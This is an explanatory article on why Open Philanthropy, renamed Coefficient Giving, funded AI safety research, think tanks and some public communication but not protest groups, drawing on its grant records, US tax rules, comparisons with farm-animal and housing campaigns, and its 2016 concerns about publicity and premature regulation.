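# Why Open Philanthropy avoided funding protest and mass advocacy on AI risk

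## Open Philanthropy, its donors and the kinds of AI advocacy

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that looks for where charitable money can do the most good and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its causes include malaria, farm animal welfare and housing policy. It also works on what its staff call global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI systems that escape human control or help someone do harm on a huge scale. It began supporting work on AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists considered the subject, and became the field's largest funder by a wide margin. For years its AI money went to researchers, training programmes and policy experts rather than to protest groups or campaigns to rouse the public, and people who worry about AI have argued at length about why.

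### Who decides and who pays

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell opened a research arm in 2011 and partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, as Karnofsky recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017).

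Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants for other entities to make with their own money. Its staff investigated proposals, and the entity that awarded the grant was usually Good Ventures, which had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page. Official announcements reflected this division. Open Philanthropy "recommended a grant" of $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, while Good Ventures "made a grant" of $20 million to a fund against lead poisoning. The arrangement continued after Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the entities that award grants today as a public charity, an advocacy fund, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes) and the Good Ventures Foundation. Most of the staff work for two other entities that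 make no grants.

The advisers and the donors have formally separate roles, but the two groups overlap. Tuna chairs the four-person board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and the other members are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger. The donors also set the overall pace of spending. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed the faster spending mainly to the couple's own wishes.

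The phrase "Open Philanthropy is funding X" can therefore mislead. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, posted a list of corrections to what he saw as common misconceptions about its grants. A commenter replied that people should drop the phrase, because staff might favour a grant that Good Ventures would not make. Muehlhauser agreed, and said his team was already trying to change its own usage. When a grant was not made, staff may have thought the work poor, or they may have liked it but found no donor willing to fund it. Good Ventures has restrictions of its own.

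Outsiders and staff disagree about how much the other donors matter. The same commenter guessed that Good Ventures supplied 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, both overall and for his own team. Published totals support his view, at least on the gross sums. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave a figure of over $200 million for 2025, out of a little more than $1 billion, or roughly a fifth. But the commenter had subtracted money that those donors would have given anyway. The totals also cover every cause from malaria to AI, so they don't show how much was ever available to an AI advocacy group that Good Ventures would not support.

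Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because this outside money had grown. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many people thought the two were the same.

### How much money goes to AI

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update written after August 2026, gives the latest official figures. The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so it is unclear whether they include grants for AI policy, which are the grants closest to advocacy.

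The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to do the most good per dollar), estimated Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million and those of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. The estimate counts only public grants, so the true gap may be wider. A group that Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to other funders, but none of comparable size.

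The couple has not run short of money. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile from late 2025, put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. A small protest group would hardly have strained the budget. But Coefficient Giving says it lacks staff time to find and assess grants, so the group would still have had to compete for a grantmaker's hours with proposals that could absorb tens of millions of dollars.

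### Four kinds of work

"Advocacy" covers a good deal, and arguments about Open Philanthropy often run together activities that it treated differently.

*Research and field-building* means producing knowledge about AI risk and paying for the training, fellowships and institutions that bring more people into the work. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, is a typical case. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time.

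*Policy advocacy* means arguing for particular laws or rules directly to officials and legislators. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research charity, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's AI staff did almost no policy advocacy themselves, but some of their grantees did. Forbes India mentions "policy advocacy and even lobbying" among the ways the couple's money was used to try to shape AI companies' behaviour.

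*Public communication* addresses the general public through journalism, films, advertising or social media. One example is Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. Its article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. Journalism of this sort informs readers and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. A campaign that tells the public what to demand is mass advocacy, which tries to influence governments or companies by changing public opinion. The boundary is not always sharp, and Coefficient Giving has recently moved closer to it. In December 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (Klemin, 2025) advertised a job building up "strategic communications capacity" in AI governance.

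*Protest* is mass advocacy that uses public demonstration or disruption against a company or government. Two groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, come up often in this debate. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations and presses politicians for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Stop AI, a smaller group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and members have been jailed for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

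### What the law allows

American tax law limits political work by charities and foundations, which could explain the missing protest grants. However, the limits fall mainly on lobbying and elections, and they depend on the legal form of the organisation that spends the money. The labels 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) come from the paragraphs of the tax code that exempt each kind of organisation from income tax.

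| Legal form | Lobbying for or against bills | Election campaigns | Lawful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes, up to a ceiling | No | Yes |
| Private foundation (a 501(c)(3) with one main donor) | In effect no | No | Yes, and may pay others to hold them |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Yes, no ceiling | Yes, if not its main activity | Yes |
| Political action committee | Not its function | Yes, this is its function | Not its function |

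The tax code defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation. A public charity that opts for the fixed ceiling may spend up to a fifth of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget on lobbying and a shrinking share of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. Only a quarter of that allowance may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means asking members of the public to contact legislators about a specific bill. Donors can deduct gifts to such a charity from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) is freer to lobby, but donors generally cannot deduct gifts to it. A political action committee (PAC) exists to elect or defeat candidates. An ordinary PAC gives to campaigns under strict caps, while a "super PAC" can spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with a candidate.

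Good Ventures faces the tightest rules because it is a private foundation. Any lobbying it funds is taxed heavily enough to act as a ban. It can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying, and it can fund the parts of a project that don't involve lobbying. It can also fund charitable work by a 501(c)(4) if it supervises how the group spends the money.

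These rules allow most work of all four kinds. A foundation can fund research and field-building, and it can fund public communication that does not urge people to contact legislators about a bill or take sides in an election. Policy advocacy is harder for a foundation to fund, yet Open Philanthropy's grantees did engage in it. A lawful demonstration outside an AI company, asking it to stop training a model, is not lobbying because it concerns no legislation, so a foundation could pay a charity to organise one.

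Civil disobedience is the exception. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service denied both kinds of tax exemption to a peace group whose main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to break local ordinances. A group whose main activity is blocking doorways would face the same problem, so the law alone might explain why no foundation money reached Stop AI, but it cannot explain why none went to PauseAI's permitted rallies.

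Open Philanthropy had already organised itself so that these rules would restrict it less. When it left GiveWell, it chose to become a limited liability company and gave up a tax deduction on its running costs. Karnofsky explained that private-foundation status would have limited the time staff could spend recommending gifts to bodies other than 501(c)(3) charities. He could imagine recommending contributions to district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. The organisation also acquired its own 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* page, which compiles public filings, records 109 grants from the fund since 2017, worth about $131 million. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* page, another compilation, lists 2025 grants including $120,000 to YIMBY Action for legal and advocacy work to get more housing built, and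 $400,000 in general support to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

The housing grant was part of a longer record of funding advocacy. Open Philanthropy was the first major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement and paid for organisers and advocates when hardly anyone else would. It has also supported campaigns that push food companies to treat farm animals better. Since it was legally able and somewhat willing to fund outside pressure, its restraint on AI was a choice specific to that field.

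### Stated, inferred and alleged reasons

Open Philanthropy appears never to have published a rule against grants to protest groups. Explanations of why it avoided funding them therefore come in three grades, and much of the confusion in the debate arises when people quote one grade as if it were another.

A *stated* reason is one that the funder or its staff gave. Muehlhauser's post contains one that bears directly on advocacy. He wrote that because his colleagues were unsure how large the risks from AI are, which matter most and what would reduce them, most of their funding went to developing talent and basic knowledge "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". This explanation is good evidence about advocacy in general, but it does not mention protest.

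An *inferred* reason is one that somebody deduces from a funder's grants. A funder that supports hundreds of research projects and no demonstrations may think little of demonstrations, but protest groups may also never have applied, or staff may have recommended one to a donor who said no. The grant lists have become a weaker guide since the renaming, because each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants where there used to be a single database.

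An *alleged* reason is one that other people attribute to the funder, such as the suggestion in the same thread that a group could lose its grant over public criticism of Good Ventures. The person making the claim may know the people involved well, but may also have a grievance or have lost a grant.

Many of the inferences about Open Philanthropy's reasons, and most of the allegations, come from rejected applicants, but a rejection is weak evidence for either. Open Philanthropy turned down the great majority of the proposals it saw, and Muehlhauser said "most guesses" about its reasons were wrong. He said staff often thought a proposal was good and important but considered another funder better placed to support it, or had other priorities that quarter. Coefficient Giving has since said it expects to keep rejecting even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

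These statements are convenient for the people who make them, since outsiders can't check their guesses against unpublished reasons. The organisation used to publish far more, including notes from nearly every conversation with an expert in its early years, but it said that practice "didn't scale well". Outsiders do sometimes guess right, or partly right. When readers of Muehlhauser's post suspected that Good Ventures wouldn't fund right-of-centre policy groups, he confirmed that it had declined some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he said the limits were vaguer and narrower than critics claimed. He added that the real problem was a shortage of promising groups to fund. A donor's restrictions and a lack of good candidates can both limit funding at the same time, and outsiders can't tell from a list of grants which was responsible.

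## What the AI grants went to, and what they left out

In late 2020 Muehlhauser compiled all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly to influence how governments and companies govern AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published by Open Philanthropy, lists 37 such grants from 2015 to 2020. It omits grants for purely technical research, so it covers the part of the AI programme most likely to include money for campaigns. By Muehlhauser's rough guesses, 22 of the grants went almost wholly to AI governance, four went partly to it, and the other eleven had it as a minor purpose.

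### The grants of 2015 to 2020

The list gives recipients and years but not grant amounts. The table below groups each grant by what it paid for, if Open Philanthropy explained that, and otherwise by the kind of work the recipient does.

| Kind of work | Entries | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Research and field-building | 23 | Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (five); 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser (three); AI Impacts (two); Future of Life Institute (two); work by the researcher Andrew Lohn (two); scholarships; Oxford University, MIT, Stanford, Yale, UCLA, George Mason University, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (one each) |
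| Expert policy work and advice, on the edge of policy advocacy | 12 | Center for a New American Security (four); Wilson Center (three); Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSIS, the World Economic Forum and the consultancies WestExec and RHGM (one each) |
| General support for a group that did some public campaigning | 2 | Future of Life Institute |
| Public communication alone | 0 | |
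| Protest | 0 | |

The twelve grants for expert policy work are the hardest to classify. Muehlhauser cited the Wilson Center and the Georgetown centre as examples of better-informed "training and advice for governments, companies, and other actors". An analyst who explains machine learning to a senator's staff may change a vote, but that is different from campaigning for a bill. Muehlhauser also said that his team supported "research and advocacy" for policy goals it had come to favour, but his examples were expert papers, by Lohn and by the former defence official Michèle Flournoy and her co-authors, on how to become confident that an advanced AI system will work properly.

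Muehlhauser opened the post with a success story of the same kind. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that led to more than 7,600 warheads being dismantled. Public pressure played no part in his account. He offered the story only to show that governing a technology can matter a great deal, and he did not claim that AI required the same approach.

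The lack of protest grants is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than it looks. PauseAI began in 2023, and hardly anyone demonstrated about catastrophic AI risk before then, so for most of these years Open Philanthropy had no such group to turn down. It could have paid somebody to start one, but the list of grants doesn't show whether it considered the idea and disliked it or never thought of it.

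### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Future of Life Institute

Two of the recipients are organisations that also campaign, and their names could suggest that Open Philanthropy was paying for activism.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation fights for digital rights through lawsuits and public campaigns, but Open Philanthropy's 2016 AI grant to it was for research. *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* describes a grant of $199,000 for "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions" under Peter Eckersley, the foundation's chief computer scientist. Open Philanthropy thought his background in policy and advocacy suited him to the work.

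The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce catastrophic risks through research and outreach, appears in the list four times. The biggest grant, of $1,186,000, paid for research. Elon Musk had promised $10 million for work on keeping AI beneficial, but the institute received more good proposals than his money could cover. Open Philanthropy made up the difference, and 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications went ahead, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). A 2017 grant of $100,000 went mainly towards another call for technical research, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*.

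In between, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000 for general support, which it could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* describes the institute's plans for 2016, two of which involved the public. One was a news operation costing about $150,000 a year. The other was a campaign, budgeted at about $100,000, to persuade universities, cities and individuals not to invest in companies that make new nuclear weapons. Nearly half of that budget was for part-time student organisers on campuses. So at least once, Open Philanthropy knowingly gave unrestricted money to an AI safety organisation that was about to run a grassroots campaign, although the campaign was about nuclear weapons rather than AI.

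Its staff weren't convinced that the institute's public writing would improve press coverage. They also thought the nuclear campaign was unlikely to achieve much, because they saw "only a weak link" between a university selling its shares and wider attitudes to nuclear policy. But they thought the field needed new voices, and that small wins could prepare the institute for more ambitious advocacy. They also wanted to find out whether the institute could run a campaign at all. Their planned follow-up questions included whether the campaign had attracted media coverage and whether any university was considering divestment.

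This is an unusually full statement of how Open Philanthropy judged a public campaign by one of its AI grantees. The staff objected on practical grounds, saying publicly that they doubted the campaign would work, but they supported the organisation anyway. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the organisation another $250,000 over two years, so the campaign evidently did not end the institute's funding.

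### Grants up to 2024

By 2024 the grants had grown, and research institutes and think tanks still received much of the money. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.1 million over three years for the Center for a New American Security's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift to RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, for its president to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for the Governance of AI $2.5 million in general support.

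One page of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, with 20 entries from January 2024, gives some idea of the usual mix. Five of the grants are listed under AI risk and total about $5.8 million. Just over half of that went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The rest paid for internships, a fellowship programme, and technical research at Harvard and FAR AI.

Open Philanthropy had also begun to fund advocacy groups. In August 2024 it recommended $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* calls a "nonprofit advocacy organization". It recommended the same amount for a sister organisation, the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes as "issue promotion", policy research and education. Together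 the two grants matched the RAND gift. In July 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation received $423,500 for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety", according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*. An exit grant is the last one before a funder withdraws. So by the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy had funded AI advocacy, or at least policy advocacy.

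Open Philanthropy had been paying to reach the general public for longer than that. In 2021 it gave $285,000 to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes cartoons about AI risk and related ideas. It added $1 million in 2023, and Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* shows a further $1.5 million in February 2024. Kurzgesagt, a much bigger science channel, had a contract worth about $3 million for short videos on platforms such as TikTok, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.3 million for Should We Studio, another video producer. The January 2024 entries include $127,070 for a documentary about AI.

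Journalism also received money. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* records $999,000 in September 2023, partly for a one-year programme that trains young reporters who want to cover AI and other new technologies and places some of them in established newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's critical article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that NBC News took on a fellow, paid by a third party, a month before it announced major layoffs.

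These grants for videos, film and journalism come to about $9 million, though far from all of the videos were about AI. They show that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund telling the public about AI risk, but its reasons were narrower than a campaigner's would be. The 2021 money for Rational Animations came from a call for projects "aimed at growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". The later Rational Animations grants and the journalism grant had the same community-building goal, and Open Philanthropy did not class them as AI governance. On those terms, a viewer who changed careers after watching a cartoon would count as a success even if public opinion did not move. None of these grants had the stated purpose of getting viewers to demand something from a government or an AI company.

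### What the database cannot show

Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, but a grant to a protest group might well have qualified as an exception. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives "impact concerns" as one reason for withholding an entry, and explains that some grantees work on contentious political issues where publicity could help their opponents prepare. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* still allows for such cases but calls them rare, and says that the databases feature "the vast majority" of grants. Tax filings provide a partial check, because a private foundation such as Good Ventures has to list its grants in a public return. Gifts made through a donor-advised fund are harder to trace, since the organisation that runs the fund need not reveal which donor suggested a particular gift.

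The database also misses some giving by other donors. A grant that Coefficient Giving formally recommends to another donor would normally get an entry, but the publishing policy doesn't call for one if a staff member informally tells a wealthy acquaintance that a campaign group is worth supporting and the acquaintance donates. Open Philanthropy also usually kept contracts out of the database, though it included the one with Kurzgesagt.

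The grant records also leave out refusals. Open Philanthropy expected to find most of its grantees through its own searches and contacts, and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. A protest group's absence from the records therefore doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy rejected it.

The grant entries that do exist rarely give reasons for the grants. Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of most grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. The frank discussion of the nuclear campaign dates from before that change. The 2024 grants to advocacy groups come with two or three sentences each, which describe the recipient but don't explain why staff had come to favour advocacy.

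Open Philanthropy has changed the listed amounts of some grants, so totals from the database, including those above, are approximate. It first listed the journalism grant at $575,000 and the 2024 grant to Rational Animations at almost $3 million, twice the later figure.

None of this makes a large hidden programme of protest grants likely, but it does limit what can safely be claimed to the published record. Up to 2024, that record contains AI grants for research, think tanks, some public communication and eventually some policy advocacy, but no grant with the stated purpose of supporting protest.

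### Campaigns for farm animals and housing

Perhaps Open Philanthropy simply disliked noisy politics. Its grants in other fields make that hard to believe.

Open Philanthropy recommended $69,900 over two years to Crate Free USA for corporate campaigns against gestation crates, the narrow metal stalls in which many pig farms keep pregnant sows. In these campaigns, activists publicly pressure a food company until it promises to change its suppliers, using tactics such as petitions, advertisements or demonstrations outside its shops. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its farm animal welfare work, following up on support from August 2022, and described it as an exit grant. The small sum shows that grantmakers could sometimes find time for a minor advocacy group.

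Other grants dealt with what happens after a company gives in. Open Philanthropy recommended $481,000 to Alianima, a Brazilian group, to get companies to carry out their pledges, and filed the grant under "Cage-Free Reforms". It also paid for campaign material. We Animals received $240,000 in 2019 to document the lives of farm animals, and Longterm Wiki's *We Animals — Content for Farm Animal Welfare Advocacy (2019)* gives the purpose as media that "advocates and others can deploy in their campaigns". The video grants on AI risk also paid for media, but no campaign was ready to use the videos.

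The housing grants were much larger. Kindora, working from tax filings, lists $2,977,361 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund to California YIMBY and $1,966,904 to Open New York in a single year. Both were for general support, so the groups could spend the money on organising and lobbying as they saw fit. The fund also gave $3 million to Californians Against Pandemics for a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes directly to the voters. This is perhaps the most awkward grant for anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy kept mass politics away from catastrophic risk, since pandemics belong to the same family of causes as AI. By comparison, the one AI grant on Kindora's list that was plainly meant for the public was $100,000 for "improving public understanding of AI safety". (Kindora dates that grant to 2025, as it does the YIMBY Action grant mentioned earlier, but GrantExec, another compiler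 of filings, gives 2024 for what appears to be the same batch of 29.)

Open Philanthropy may have treated AI differently partly because movements already existed in the other causes. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe work on extreme AI risk as an elite-led project that treated AI as a technical issue. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs as social problems from early on and built mass movements around them. A funder entering farm animal welfare could choose among groups that already knew how to run a campaign, while AI had almost no such groups. But this explanation doesn't fit housing well, because Open Philanthropy backed a young movement there despite a shortage of campaigners.

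AI campaigners also had clear targets. A pig campaign needs a well-known company with a reputation to lose, and OpenAI and Google fit that description at least as well as a supermarket chain does. A campaign against an AI company may be less likely to win, because a supermarket can change its pork supplier without giving up its main business, while an AI developer that stopped training new models would give up far more.

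Results are easier to count in animal welfare and housing than in AI. Animal welfare groups can count the companies that sign cage-free pledges, and auditors can check later whether the hens are out of their cages. Housing groups can point to bills passed and homes built. An AI campaign might win a few sympathetic headlines without giving a grantmaker any way to tell whether catastrophe had become less likely. But staff were also sceptical of the nuclear divestment campaign, even though the institutions that sold their shares could be counted. They doubted that a win would lead to the outcome they cared about.

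The fields differ most in what campaigners demand. Open Philanthropy's staff had little doubt that a sow is better off outside a crate, or that expensive cities need more homes, so a successful campaign would achieve something they already wanted. PauseAI's demand for an international halt is just as clear, but Open Philanthropy did not share the group's confidence that it was the right one. In his 2020 post, Muehlhauser wrote that his team often could not tell whether achieving a given AI policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run.

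## The fear that publicity would bring bad regulation and hostile researchers

Long before PauseAI existed, Open Philanthropy had described one way AI advocacy could do harm. In 2016 it announced that it would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky set out the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He planned to put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other cause. But he also thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good", and his first example was publicity.

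His warning is a stated reason for caution about publicity, but he did not mention demonstrations. Applying it to protest groups is an inference, though a natural one, since protests are among the most visible ways to publicize a subject.

### The argument of 2016

Karnofsky did not set the argument out in steps, but it rests on four claims:

1. Efforts to raise the profile of AI risk lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage.
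2. Such coverage makes premature regulation more likely.
3. Regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do more harm than good.
4. AI researchers who oppose regulation would become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

He believed publicity had already distorted media coverage "to some degree", though he gave no examples. He also called premature regulation "already a live risk".

He thought regulation would do harm because the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good. Rules might slow their development, or drive research underground or abroad. Rules written in 2016 would have applied to systems like the one that had learned to play Atari games, but he was worried about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, but also thought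 it could easily be more than a century away.

Even if no regulation came, researchers could turn hostile just because they thought somebody was stirring up fear. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take the lead in thinking about the risks, and he considered them the best judges of which technical problems were worth funding. If Open Philanthropy lost their goodwill, it would lose its advisers and many of its potential grantees.

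He was still interested in supporting institutions that would publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if their answer was "not for the foreseeable future". Open Philanthropy later funded think tanks that roughly fit this description. But he worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it.

Karnofsky and his colleagues also requested conversations with 35 AI and machine-learning researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find critics, and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest with students and junior researchers. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the risks but seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's aims, and staff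 came away slightly more optimistic about the cause.

These results suggest that the fear of a hostile profession was somewhat exaggerated, but they are weak evidence. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk. Academics also have reason to be agreeable to someone who may soon give them grants. And the researchers were reacting to a funder's plans to support research, whereas Karnofsky feared how they would react to a public scare that brought regulation.

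### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser looked for historical lessons the following year and wrote them up in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He wanted to know how young fields of research or advocacy had grown and how much philanthropists had helped. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it was in mid-2016, and he expected Open Philanthropy to apply the lessons to AI first.

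Two of his cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, were failures, or at least disappointments. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer save them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by joining atoms precisely. Its founder, Eric Drexler, attracted public attention from the mid-1980s, but the American government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded him and backed more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

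Muehlhauser noticed a similar sequence in both fields. Their early advocates wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work. They got a lot of media attention, which annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who thought that ideas with no good evidence behind them were getting more notice than their own work. Some also wrongly suspected that the newcomers were getting a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by being dismissive of the established fields, which were the obvious places to look for recruits and research funding.

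The scientists then shut the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The professional societies denied promotion to members with links to cryonics or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to keep others from joining. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Cryobiologists also wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

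Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether the factors he had identified had much effect. He warned that the cryonicist who wrote the history might be biased, and that doubts about whether the technologies could work at all might entirely explain the slow growth, in which case better manners and less publicity would have made no difference. He had also studied these two fields less thoroughly than his main case, bioethics.

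The parallel with AI risk was still reasonable at the time. Karnofsky had observed that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research. They were outsiders making alarming claims about somebody else's field, and they had not yet produced much technical work. But the example of cryonics is a reason to do the technical work before seeking public attention, and that reason gets weaker as the work accumulates. Open Philanthropy had been funding such work for about eight years when PauseAI began.

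### Movements that grew through publicity

Muehlhauser's other cases are mixed, and some support mass advocacy. He concluded that the obvious methods of building a young field often work, and his examples for an advocacy community included student clubs, local gatherings and popular media.

American environmentalism grew quickly. The share of people in a Gallup poll who chose air and water pollution as a national problem that deserved more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. About 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day that April, at some 12,000 locally organised events. Foundations gave early money to nearly all the new environmental organisations, but big donors helped with very few of the Earth Day events. The largest environmental groups eventually got most of their money from individuals and small donors.

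Not all of the environmental movement's victories came from its size. A 1969 law made federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects, and suing agencies under it became one of the movement's most important tactics. But Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill, and the major environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with its passage. They were then lucky that judges interpreted its vague wording broadly. Public concern may have made the bill easier to pass, but this history doesn't show that a funder could have got such a law passed by paying for marches.

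Animal advocacy also relied mostly on members and small donors, and large philanthropists arrived late. The link between publicity and regulation is easier to follow here. In 2008 California voters approved a ban on crates for pregnant sows and veal calves. The Humane Society of the United States, a large animal welfare group, then announced plans for similar votes in other states. Farm producers in Michigan and Colorado lobbied for bans to avoid the campaigns, and producers in Ohio agreed to a compromise. The campaigners had wanted regulation and got it by rousing the public. Karnofsky feared the same process in AI because he thought the regulation would be bad.

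Bioethics shows that outsiders can annoy a profession and still succeed. In the 1960s, theologians and philosophers began to claim expertise in medical ethics, which American doctors had neglected, and many doctors resented it. But when courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had done enough work to be accepted as the experts. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million of early funding had helped to transform the field. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI researchers are unlikely to leave the design of AI to philosophers. The example also supports funding scholars more than funding protesters.

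Open Philanthropy's approach to AI most resembled that of the supporters of free-market economics, who spent decades cultivating academics and think tanks. But Muehlhauser suspected that the biggest reason free-market economics succeeded was that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who were happy to pay to spread it. He doubted that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such backers. Strict limits on AI would cost some very rich companies a lot of money, so in this respect AI safety looks more like environmentalism, which grew by mobilising the public.

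### Whether the coverage was crude

An open letter in July 2026 was a good test of Karnofsky's claim about the media. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was about the prospect that AI systems would soon automate AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of that work, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

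Some journalists missed the distinction. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the employees had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The Australian Computer Society's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* (2026) said they were begging for a slowdown. It also used the letter's phrase "beyond our ability to understand or control" to describe something that already existed, although the signatories had been warning about a future risk. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) was more accurate, explaining that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause, only for the ability to brake if necessary.

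Karnofsky's claim about coverage has therefore held up well. Senior scientists chose their words carefully, and reporters simplified them within days. But the claim applies to expert statements too, so it is a weaker reason to avoid protest groups in particular. PauseAI may be harder to misreport, since reporters can accurately summarize its position as wanting a pause.

### The regulation that came and the regulation that didn't

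Crude coverage would do little damage unless it led to bad laws, and for several years after 2016 it led to none. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. His warning got wide coverage, but no American law restricting AI research followed. Open Philanthropy's restraint can't explain this, since Musk reached far more people than any of its grantees could. The risk of premature regulation may have been real in 2016, but it turned out to be smaller than Karnofsky feared.

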